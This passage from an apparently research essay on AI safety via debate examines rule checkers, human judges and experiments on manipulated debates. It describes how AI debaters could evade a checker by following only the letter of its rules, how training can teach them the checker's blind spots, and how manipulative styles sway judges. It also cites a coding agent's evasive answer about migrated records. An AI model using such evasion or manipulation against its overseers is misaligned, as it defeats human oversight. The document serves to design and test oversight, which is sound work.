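| 2% | 11% | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 16.6% | 66% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 58.9% | 99.5% | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The judge learns almost nothing from counting flags at the highest false alarm rate, but the count would be quite informative at the lowest. For an honest debater to have a 90% chance of finishing without a flag, the checker's false alarm rate would have to be below about 1.7%.

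Real errors would not be independent. A checker that treats appeals to experts as fallacies will flag a debater every time it cites one, so some honest debaters would get no flags and others would get many. Which false-positive rate applies depends on how the debaters argue. An honest agent that reasons from tests, comparisons and expert opinion uses the argument schemes that detectors often mistake for fallacies, so the highest rate may be the most relevant for a detector like the one in the experiment. A stronger model might have a much lower rate, which the designer can measure by running the model on sound arguments from the same kind of dialogue.

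The damage also depends on what a flag does. If each flag reduces a debater's score, an honest debater will learn to avoid analogies and expert testimony even where they are the best evidence available. It is better for the checker to turn the flag into a critical question, such as "Is the test copy up to date?", than to announce a false analogy. An honest debater with a good answer loses only the time it takes to give it. The judge gets a fact instead of an accusation, and can ignore a question that seems pointless.

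### How debaters get round a checker

A debater trying to win will adapt to whatever the checker measures, most simply by following only the letter of the rules. If a program checks only that every challenge gets a reply, any reply will pass, including the agent's evasive answer about copying all 200,000 records. A debater can also evade the ban on repeating a move by rewording it, or weaken a claim without formally retracting it.

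A model can look for these evasions by comparing each reply with the question it is supposed to answer. It will make mistakes, so the program should keep the original challenge open until the challenger or the judge closes it. The judge needs this power because a challenger could abuse the rule by never accepting an answer.

Debaters may also accuse each other of fallacies as a tactic. The accused debater then has to defend itself in space it could have used for evidence. If the checker is prone to false alarms, it will often uphold false accusations. The detector that flagged 58.9% of sound arguments would uphold more than half of the accusations made by a debater who challenged every sound argument of a matching kind.

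In pragma-dialectics, an accusation is itself a standpoint that the accuser has to defend, which suggests a remedy. The designer can require the accuser to quote the move and name the rule, and can let the accused reply without counting the reply towards its word limit. The designer could also fine the accuser if the accusation fails, much as Krabbe proposes fining a party that tries to end a discussion too early. The fine has to be small, or debaters will leave real violations unchallenged. Accusations of misquotation need no fine, since a program can settle them immediately by searching the transcript.

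The hardest problem arises when developers use the checker's verdicts to train the debaters. As with a human judge, training then favours violations that the checker misses. Recorded violations would fall, which would look like progress. A checker built from the same model as the debaters may be especially likely to miss violations, because it may accept the same bad arguments.

A designer can compare the verdicts of the checker used in training with those of a second checker kept out of it. If the first finds fewer and fewer violations while the second does not, the debaters have probably learned which violations the first one misses. The second checker has to stay out of training, or the debaters would start learning what it misses too.

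People should also read some of the moves that no checker flagged, because reviewing flagged moves can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. If people read 50 randomly chosen unflagged moves and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of unflagged moves break a rule, assuming they recognise a violation when they see one.

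## What ordinary people judge to be reasonable

People who audit a rule checker and judges of oversight dialogues have to recognise violations, but most of them will never have studied argumentation. In thirteen years of tests, the Amsterdam school found that untrained people can usually tell a fallacy from a sound move when the example is short and clear. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that judges of a whole debate may still favour the side that argues badly.

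### Rating one move at a time

The Conceptions of Reasonableness project ran from 1995 to 2008 and covered 24 types of fallacy in about 50 experiments. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011) summarise the results in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*. The participants, mostly Dutch secondary-school pupils, read short dialogues between two speakers, A and B. They rated B's last contribution on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as the neutral point. Each type of fallacy appeared in several dialogues, so no result depended on a single example.

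In one dialogue, A says that a Ford simply drives better, and B replies that A doesn't know the first thing about cars, which is an abusive attack. In another, A recommends the company Stelcom for improving the dikes because no other Dutch contractor can handle such a big job. B replies that A's father-in-law owns Stelcom, which is a circumstantial attack. In a third, A criticises B's statistics, and B replies that A's own statistics are not up to the mark either, which is a "you too" attack.

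The participants also rated sound replies, some of which were just as personal. When A claims impeccable scientific integrity, for example, B may point out that A has tampered with research results twice. B's reply is sound because A's integrity is the subject of the discussion.

The table gives the average ratings for about half of the moves tested.

| Stage | Move | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart | Effect size |
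|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Abusive personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 | 0.47 |
| Confrontation | Circumstantial personal attack | 3.89 | 5.29 | 0.21 |
| Confrontation | "You too" | 4.45 | 5.29 | 0.14 |
| Confrontation | Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 | 0.57 |
| Confrontation | Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 | 0.13 |
| Confrontation | Declaring a standpoint taboo | 2.79 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
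| Opening | Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 | 0.36 |
| Opening | Presenting a standpoint as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 | 0.24 |
| Argumentation | Arguing from bad consequences, logical form | 3.92 | 4.39 | 0.00 |
| Argumentation | Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 | 0.40 |
| Argumentation | Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 | 0.25 |
| Argumentation | False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 | 0.29 |
| Concluding | *Ad ignorantiam* | 2.56 | 5.56 | 0.50 |

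The effect size runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the participants separated a fallacy from its sound counterpart. It depends on both the gap between the average ratings and how consistent the ratings were. Appeals to popularity have a larger gap (3.11 points) than declaring a standpoint taboo (2.35 points) but a smaller effect size, presumably because their ratings varied more.

In the researchers' overview of these ratings, only the logical form of arguing from bad consequences did not differ significantly from its sound counterpart. This form rejects a factual claim because something unpleasant would follow from it, as in "Evolution can't be true, because then we would be descended from apes, and that is a horrible idea." The pattern resembles *reductio ad absurdum*, which soundly rejects a claim because something false would follow from it. The participants were unsure how to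 judge either version. Van Eemeren and Garssen later wrote in *And then you are left holding the baby!* (2019) that ordinary people had judged this fallacy very unreasonable. However, its average rating of 3.92 is practically neutral.

In the 2009 book on the project, van Eemeren and his co-authors average the effect sizes for each rule. The averages are 0.41 for the obligation to defend, 0.35 for the freedom rule, 0.26 for the argument scheme rule and 0.50 for the concluding rule, though the last comes from a single fallacy. The low figure for argument schemes is a problem for oversight because most arguments between AI debaters fall under that rule. Misused schemes are also hard for automatic detectors to distinguish from sound ones, so the argument scheme rule may be where both people and programs need the most help.

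### The same ranking in five countries

Van Eemeren and his colleagues repeated the study of personal attacks many times. The table shows the average ratings in the original experiment and in the replications abroad.

| Sample | Abusive | Circumstantial | "You too" | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (original) | 2.91 | 3.89 | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Britain | 3.32 | 4.13 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| Germany | 2.99 | 3.52 | 3.93 | 4.88 |
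| Spain (first) | 3.51 | 4.23 | 4.49 | 4.93 |
| Spain (second) | 3.01 | 3.61 | 3.99 | 4.97 |
| Indonesia | 3.21 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 5.10 |

The order is the same in all six samples, so the ranking is not peculiar to one group of Dutch pupils. The absolute ratings are less stable. The circumstantial attack scores above or very near the neutral point in three of the samples, and "you too" scores above it in four.

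How people judge "you too" depends partly on context. In scientific discussions, the Dutch participants gave it average ratings between 2.83 and 3.83 across experiments, on the unreasonable side of the scale. In other settings they often accepted it. Van Eemeren and his colleagues find this understandable, since people expect serious discussion partners to act consistently with what they say. Designers of oversight dialogues therefore can't rely on judges to discount "you too" unless the judges are told why it is irrelevant.

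Two further experiments tested what people expect of each other. In the first, 56 pupils, most of them 16 or 17, gave their own ratings of some dialogues and rated other dialogues as they thought friends or relatives would. The kinds of move ranked in the same order both ways. Abusive attacks averaged 2.90 in the pupils' own ratings and 3.28 in the ratings they expected from others, while sound replies averaged 4.77 and 4.94. Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that people expect others to share their standards. However, finding no significant difference among 56 pupils is weak evidence that none exists, and the pupils' tendency to expect slightly milder ratings from others for these two kinds of move came close to significance. The pupils also rated "you too" replies about as highly as sound ones.

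In the second experiment, 59 students aged 18 or 19 rated how far B had broken a norm, from 1 ("absolutely") to 7 ("not at all"). Abusive attacks averaged 2.97, circumstantial attacks 3.64, "you too" attacks 4.18 and sound replies 4.76. So the students treated the worst attacks as blameworthy as well as weak.

Both findings help explain strategic manoeuvring, because arguers have a reason to disguise a fallacy if they expect listeners to notice an open one and hold it against them.

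### What the ratings leave open

The experiments covered only four of the ten rules: freedom, the obligation to defend, argument schemes and concluding. *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* (2010), a conference paper on the project, points out that violations of other rules might give different results. The untested rules include relevance and starting points, which both matter in oversight. The coding agent broke the relevance rule when it answered a question about simultaneous changes by saying that its script had copied all 200,000 records. The Amsterdam data don't show how many people would have objected to that answer.

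The paper also calls the dialogues nearly trivial. The researchers deliberately kept them simple because they wanted to know whether people agree with the rules. They used fallacies that were hard to misread and mostly avoided topics on which participants had strong feelings. Garssen (2008) explains in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks* that the project measured opinions about clear cases. It did not measure how well people recognise fallacies, and a judge needs to recognise them as well as agree with the rules.

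To answer the criticism that the test material was artificial, the researchers used real letters from Dutch newspapers and magazines. They started with 83 letters, kept those that replied to an earlier letter or a publicly known opinion, and removed those that were long, politically charged or contained several personal attacks. 100 students then rated 12 letters each. In one half of the group, abusive letters averaged 3.26, circumstantial attacks 4.41 and sound letters 5.28. In the other half, abusive letters averaged 3.63, "you too" attacks 4.77 and sound letters 5.10. The familiar ranking held for real writing, but circumstantial and "you too" attacks both averaged on the reasonable side of the scale.

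The researchers highlighted the passage with the fallacy for half of the students, but found no significant difference overall. Among the students who also read "you too" letters, the abusive letters averaged 3.19 with highlighting and 4.13 without it. Among those who read circumstantial attacks instead, the averages were 3.37 and 3.15, a small difference in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives a designer little reason to think that highlighting alone would make judges stricter.

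The age of the participants seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers had bank employees judge the personal attacks, the ranking was the same and the older participants were stricter. The researchers also measured how polite each reply was and found that politeness played only a marginal role in the results.

*The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (De Angelis, 2012) raises a harder objection, that people may reject a move for reasons unrelated to the rule it breaks. In one dialogue, a child asks for more pocket money and the parent threatens to box the child's ears. A participant may rate this as unreasonable because they think nobody should hit children. The rating is evidence for the freedom rule only if the participant objects to the parent silencing the child, and it doesn't show which reason the participant had.

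The researchers asked many participants to explain their ratings. Most found this extremely difficult and often left the question blank. One wrote, "I clearly feel there is something wrong, but I can't tell you why". Participants did best with shifting the burden of proof, where nearly all could state the rule. But they did not apply it consistently, and appealed to it much less often when someone evaded the burden of proof by giving a personal guarantee. Van Eemeren and his co-authors compare the participants to native speakers, who reject an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are only indirect evidence for the rules.

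The comparison is fair but limited, and it does not answer De Angelis's objection, because a sentence can also sound wrong for more than one reason. The reason for a judgment matters in oversight because someone who rejects a threat for being cruel may not object to one that sounds kind.

De Angelis also doubts that a seven-point scale suits a theory in which a speaker either breaks a rule or does not. *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* adds that averages make sense only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and that they hide how many people disagreed. Van Eemeren and his co-authors reply that the rankings could not be so consistent if everyone understood "reasonable" differently. That is a good answer to the worry about what the word means to participants, but it does not address the hidden disagreement. They concede that for many fallacies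 a good number of participants thought quite differently from the average. An oversight dialogue may have just one judge, who could differ from the average in the same way.

### Opinions about the topic

When the topics were controversial, the participants' own views affected their ratings. In one dialogue, A claims that research has proved that white people are more intelligent than black people, and B says the subject must not be discussed. In another, A criticises the current policy on euthanasia, and B's party refuses to discuss it because the subject is taboo. B breaks the freedom rule both times, but participants found only the refusal to discuss euthanasia unreasonable. In general, the more they agreed with a standpoint, the less reasonable they found any attack on it, whether fallacious or sound.

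The researchers regard this as prejudice interfering with an otherwise rational judgement. De Angelis suggests instead that the participants may have thought the freedom rule did not apply to a claim so plainly unacceptable. He would test the theory on cases where a rule conflicts with something else people care about, because people fully accept a rule only if they give it priority in such a conflict.

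The data don't show which explanation is right, but on either one, a judge who already favours an answer will tend to be lenient towards fallacies that support it. Participants were also more lenient towards speakers who refused to defend a familiar claim. In a mixed dispute, they rated the refusal 2.72 on average if the standpoint had no presumption in its favour, and 3.45 if people would normally take it to be true. An AI debater defending conventional wisdom could therefore be penalised less than its opponent for evading questions.

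### Whether acceptance matters

Van Eemeren and his co-authors acknowledge that even if everyone accepted all ten rules, this would not show that the rules help to resolve disagreements. They hold that no experiment on people's norms can prove or disprove a rule's problem validity, because facts about what people accept do not determine what they ought to accept. *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* asks what purpose the experiments then serve. If people accept a rule once they understand what it is good for, it should not matter whether they accepted it before hearing of it.

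According to the paper, the exceptions are the most useful part because they show which rules work without training. Designers should read the data the same way. Judges need to be taught about "you too" replies and about rejecting facts because of their consequences, but not about threats of violence.

Acceptance is also especially important in oversight dialogues, because the judge's verdict is often the only penalty for breaking a rule. A rule that the judge does not accept then has no force unless somebody else enforces it, whereas two people settling their own argument can agree on any rules they like. To find out whether judges accept a rule, the designer can show it to them and ask, which the paper also mentions as the more direct method.

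### Fallacies in disguise

People consistently disapprove of fallacies, so it is puzzling that fallacies are so common and so often go unnoticed. Garssen's explanation for abusive attacks is that they can look like legitimate questions about expertise. If A had said, "Take it from me as a mechanic, a Ford drives better," B could properly have tested this argument from authority by replying that A knows nothing about cars. In the original dialogue A claims no expertise, so with the same words B merely dismisses A as not worth listening to.

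Garssen's real example is a quarrel on Dutch television. A journalist said it was immoral for a lawyer to defend a man suspected of killing one of the lawyer's former clients. The lawyer replied that the journalist was a mere quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. The journalist had made a moral claim and never presented himself as a legal expert, but neither the interviewer nor later commentators objected to the reply.

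*The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012) tested this explanation. In two experiments, people judged abusive attacks less unreasonable when they looked like critical questions about an authority than when they were clearly abusive.

Threats can pass as advice in the same way. For *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) wrote 42 dialogues, six for each of seven kinds of move, including open threats, disguised threats and sound arguments. In one of the open threats, an employee who wants a promotion mentions the employer's "creative" tax returns. In one of the disguised threats, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, since finding another leading lady would be a nuisance. The advice seems to be in her interest, and losing the role would not appear to be the stage manager's doing.

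As predicted, people found the disguised threats less unreasonable. But the two examples also differ in severity, because blackmail is worse than recasting a role. If the other dialogues differed in the same way, the disguise would account for only part of the result. *For your own good* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie, 2026) repeated the study in China, and van Eemeren and colleagues report that the results confirmed those from the Netherlands.

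These experiments measure how reasonable a move seems, not how well it persuades. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels treat their tests of what people know and expect as preconditions for research on persuasion. *Are Insinuated Ad Hominem Arguments Rhetorically Effective?* (2025) addresses persuasion more directly. It reports that in earlier studies, speakers who hinted at a personal attack while disagreeing with someone seemed more persuasive and trustworthy than those who attacked openly, though the advantage depends on conditions.

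Judges who are told only to watch for personal attacks would miss the hints and the friendly advice. It would be better to have them ask what reason, if any, a remark gives for accepting the claim under discussion. The stage manager's advice gives the actress a motive for wearing the costume but no reason to think it suits the role.

### Reasonable, rational and probable

The word "reasonable" may lead people to favour some qualities over others. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues reported in 2020 that people associate rationality with logic and the pursuit of one's own preferences, and reasonableness with fairness and attention to circumstances. In pragma-dialectics, by contrast, a move is reasonable if it helps to resolve a disagreement on its merits.

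The everyday meaning of "reasonable" overlaps with its meaning in critical discussion, since silencing an opponent is both unfair and unhelpful. But a courteous, attentive debater can still be wrong, so an instruction to reward "the more reasonable debater" could favour good manners over good evidence. It is safer to ask the judge which answer is true, and to ask separately how the debate was conducted.

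The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford give a different account of fallacies, based on probability. They argue that the strength of an argument depends on how much it should change someone's degree of belief, so arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. On this Bayesian view, people who are persuaded by some supposed fallacies are not necessarily making a mistake.

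The dialogue about the dikes can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Stelcom is the best company. An impartial engineer would recommend Stelcom with 90% probability if it were the best and 20% if it were not. After that recommendation, the listener's confidence should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An engineer whose father-in-law owns the company might recommend it with 95% probability in either case. That recommendation provides no evidence about whether Stelcom is the best, so the listener's confidence should stay at 50%.

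B's remark about the father-in-law is therefore a good reason to give less weight to A's word. But it can only bring the listener back to 50%, because it isn't evidence that Stelcom is a bad choice. It also doesn't address A's argument that no other contractor can handle such a big job, which the listener can check without trusting A. Pragma-dialecticians call the remark a fallacy because B uses it to dismiss A instead of answering the argument.

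The Bayesian calculation may help to explain why people were fairly lenient towards circumstantial attacks, rating them 3.89 on average, while the freedom rule explains why they still rated them well below a sound reply. For an oversight dialogue, the calculation also shows that a remark about a debater's motives is worth hearing if the judge has to rely on that debater's word, but matters little if the judge can check the evidence directly.

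### Verdicts on manipulated debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people for verdicts instead of ratings. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers often suspected them. Neither model could invent evidence. In each six-turn debate, both sides presented facts, argued for their accusations and then gave rebuttals.

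The researchers made one ordinary debate from each story and 16 manipulated versions, giving 68 debates in all. In each manipulated version, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement. There were four such styles:

- **Anchoring** takes advantage of people's tendency to give too much weight to what they read early on.
- **Fallacy oversight** relies on people's failure to notice bad reasoning.
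- **Pro-jargon** exploits the impression that technical language is a sign of expertise.
- **Verbosity** exploits the impression that a longer argument is a better one.

Half of the manipulated debates gave the advantage to the side accusing the real culprit and half to the other side. This let the researchers separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

The analysis covered the verdicts of 369 people recruited online, each of whom read one debate and chose the guilty suspect. Participants had to read the turns in order and spend a minimum amount of time on each. They received an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

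When the first speaker used a manipulative style, 67% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with only 50% when the second speaker used one. Half of this difference is the average shift towards the manipulative speaker. Liu and colleagues estimate it more exactly at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If judges would otherwise split evenly on a question, the manipulative speaker would win about 59% of the time.

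The effects of the individual styles are much less certain, because only about a quarter of the manipulated debates used each one.

| Style | Estimated shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Pro-jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy oversight | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

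None of the four estimates is statistically significant on its own, and there is no sign that the styles differ in strength. The experiment therefore does not prove that fallacies alone move judges, but the data are compatible with a shift of 18 points, so it does not show that fallacies are harmless either.

The fallacies also differed. Liu and colleagues used seven kinds, including straw men, false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and begging the question. None is on the Amsterdam list, although one of them, judging a claim by its origin, resembles a personal attack. So nobody has yet shown that people rate a fallacy as unreasonable and are then persuaded by the same fallacy in a debate.

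The other three styles are harder to catch with the rules of critical discussion. A debater can write at length or choose the order of its points carefully without breaking any of the ten rules. Jargon might violate the language use rule if the judge cannot understand it, but not if it merely sounds impressive. Even a perfect rule checker would therefore miss much of what influenced these judges. Word limits deal with verbosity more directly, and a judge can ask for technical terms to be explained in plain language.

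### Two reasons for caution about the 8.6 points

The researchers tested every manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies only to debates that had already swayed a model, and an average attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep using the manipulations that worked.

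More importantly, the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. To keep the versions comparable, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments, so if one debater misrepresented its opponent, the opponent's rebuttal did not mention it. Yet the case for debate rests largely on the hope that an opponent will expose such moves. The experiment measures how vulnerable judges are when nobody points out the trick. A debater allowed to object might reduce or remove the shift.

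The same method also provides evidence against using a general quality score as a safeguard. A language model graded both sides of every debate on criteria including clarity, evidence, argumentation and conduct, and the researchers kept only debates in which both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. Debates with deliberate fallacies could therefore get high scores for overall quality, which is another reason to give a rule checker specific questions.

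### Who noticed

After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything biased in the debate. Of the 297 people who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) identified the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) named the right style.

Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that noticing a manipulation helps people discount it. But judges were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected an argument may have been quicker to call it biased. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to warn only some judges before they decide.

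Among the many participants who also explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. This too is only a correlation, since careful readers may both look at physical evidence and reach better verdicts. Still, it is consistent with the advice to base starting points on things the judge can check, such as logs and test results.

### The advantage of speaking first

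Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether or not that speaker was right. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect.

The judges may also have preferred the first speaker because of the stories themselves. The researchers had the culprit's accuser speak first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, but they never reversed the order within a story. With only four stories, the first speaker could easily have had the more convincing case in most of them, and judges would then have preferred that case even if it had come second.

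By contrast, the second speaker usually won in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran with a language model as judge, although the speakers had not been given comparable sides. A designer should not assume that speaking first or second is an advantage. The simplest precaution is to show each debate to two judges in opposite orders and to treat a disagreement as a sign that the order may have mattered. This works for opening statements, but not for rebuttals, which respond to what came before.

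### Disapproving of a fallacy and following it anyway

The Amsterdam participants rated one reply at a time, so they knew exactly which sentence to examine and did not need to decide who was right. Liu and colleagues' judges had to follow six turns, remember the evidence and choose a suspect. Most of a judge's attention in such a task goes to the story, and the quality of an individual inference matters only if the judge stops to examine it.

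People also tend to give a speaker the benefit of the doubt. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain that when a remark has both a reasonable and an unreasonable reading, listeners normally choose the reasonable one unless they notice a reason not to. This habit is sensible in conversation, where most people mean well, but less so when judging an AI debater that has learned how to win.

The Amsterdam participants often sensed a fallacy without being able to explain it. A judge in that position cannot tell how much of the argument to reject. If Alice gives three reasons for installing a software update and one of them is a false analogy, the judge should ignore the analogy and keep the other two. A judge who has only a vague feeling that Alice is being unfair may instead excuse the analogy or reject everything she says.

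Finally, a fallacious argument can still influence a judge after someone has objected to it. A personal attack may contain a true and relevant fact, as in the case of the father-in-law. The judge would be right to remember that fact, but it is hard to give it only the weight it deserves.

These explanations are plausible but untested in this setting. An experiment could show people the same fallacies twice, first in a debate they have to decide and later as single moves they have to rate. If people were persuaded by a move that they later rate as unreasonable, the problem is probably attention. If they rate the move as reasonable, they need instruction.

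A designer can already use the difference between the two tasks by giving them to different people. One person judges the debate while others rate single moves, each shown with the question it was meant to answer. The raters do not need to know which side made the move, and they should have no strong opinion on the topic, since opinions distorted the ratings in Amsterdam. For the migration, a rater would see the question "Was anyone changing records during the test?" beside the agent's reply that the script had copied all 200,000 records. When the two are side by side, it is fairly obvious that the reply does not answer the question.

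The debater should see the raters' objections before the judge decides, so that it can answer them, and the judge should see each objection together with the answer. Raters could then point out a bad move while it could still affect the decision, which nobody could do in Liu and colleagues' debates.

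## Testing a staged dialogue against debate and consultancy

A staged dialogue takes longer than plain debate, because the debaters must agree on terms before they argue and must record their concessions afterwards. The extra time is justified only if judges reach the right answer more often or better recognize when they might be wrong. Nobody has published a comparison that tests this, but experiments on simpler protocols suggest what one should include and how many judges it would need.

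### Baselines, measures and missing stages

The lowest baseline is a judge who answers without help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who simply chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or the people by themselves. Almost any assistance may therefore beat an unaided judge, so beating one is weak evidence that the four stages help.

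The next baseline is consultancy. In the usual version, the consultant has an even chance of being dishonest. This makes consultancy look worse than it does when the model defends its own answer, so the designer should run both versions. The last baseline is plain debate, with the same models, questions and total number of words as the staged dialogue.

Accuracy is the share of judges who choose the right answer. Calibration is how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy. For example, well-calibrated judges who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 11 percentage points in debates between people and 17 in consultancies. The debates also took less of the judge's time, because they were 68% as long as the consultancies.

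A designer should also count the judges who began with the right answer and finished with the wrong one. Average accuracy hides this harm, because a protocol that corrects twenty judges and misleads fifteen scores the same as one that corrects five and misleads nobody. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes checks that let a false claim through from checks that the person carries out incorrectly. The first problem calls for a better test among the starting points, and the second for a simpler one.

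To find out which stages matter, the designer can run versions of the dialogue with one stage missing.

| Version | What the designer takes out |
|---|---|
| No confrontation stage | The chance to restate the disagreement or to say that both answers are wrong |
| No opening stage | Agreed starting points, agreed tests and the burden of proof |
| Short argumentation stage | Everything after one objection and one reply |
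| No concluding stage | Retractions, and the record of what each side conceded |

The argumentation stage cannot be removed entirely, because the judge would then have nothing to read. In each version, the debaters should fill the freed space with ordinary argument. Otherwise a stage might seem to help only because it made the dialogue longer.

### Why hiding a text made debate look better

Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge and allowed longer debates, and judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage (78%, against 80% with consultancy). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful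 Answers*, got better results from models by having each write up to 16 arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Their human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate, and their model judges 48%, 54% and 76%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but on tasks without a hidden text they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering directly.

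A judge who cannot see the story starts at about 50% and learns a missing fact from every accurate quotation. A second debater will quote the passages that the first one leaves out. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the key evidence. So part of debate's advantage came from finding evidence, and we cannot tell from experiments with a hidden text how much came from better reasoning about it. The operations manager, by contrast, can open the migration script but cannot tell what it does.

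### People judging debates about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested debate on 507 human judges, without a hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 questions on ten topics in science and technology, such as exoplanets and mirror life, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant without looking anything up, and then chose again.

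One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned them, and the incorrect one was that it funded research and then lost interest. One debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater, who had not yet seen this argument, wrote in the same round, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." An opening stage would have made both debaters say whether Concorde carried paying passengers and agree on a source that could settle it.

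The table gives the results for the simplest form of debate and for consultancy. The counts follow from the percentages that the researchers report.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Began wrong and ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
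| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The rise with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy corrected mistaken judges about as often as debate did, but it also misled nearly half of those who had been right. Debate's clearest advantage was that it misled far fewer of them. Consultancy probably misled more because a consultant pulls judges towards the answer it has to defend, and that answer was false half the time.

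The direct comparison between the two protocols is less secure. Their final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, which is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The changes in accuracy differ by 18.8 points, or about 2.1 standard errors, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Debate raised the accuracy of judges with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still less than half.

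Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their confidence was more informative after debate. Of all the judges who read a debate and answered its question, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a score of 75 is not a probability. Researchers testing calibration should ask judges for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did.

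In another condition, 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly above chance. Because they were right about as often as judges who answered the debated question, the researchers conclude that the benefit appears to carry over, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points. They also wrote all the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

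### Voting and forced agreement

The largest gains came from combining the verdicts of several judges. The researchers sorted 216 judges, who had decided separately, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, but that is 47 groups instead of 45, so the increase may be due to chance.

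Majority voting should produce an improvement of roughly this size. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

In a further condition, judges talked in small groups after the debate, with a neutral coordinator. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

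Requiring agreement lowered accuracy, at least among models. Each panel had three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and each judge was instructed to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. When panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop was largest in panels where most judges started with a true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it did not. In panels that did not have to agree, judges with the right answer switched to the majority's answer somewhat more often than judges with the wrong one, though that difference could be due to chance.

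Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models. They did not test a mixed panel that had to agree.

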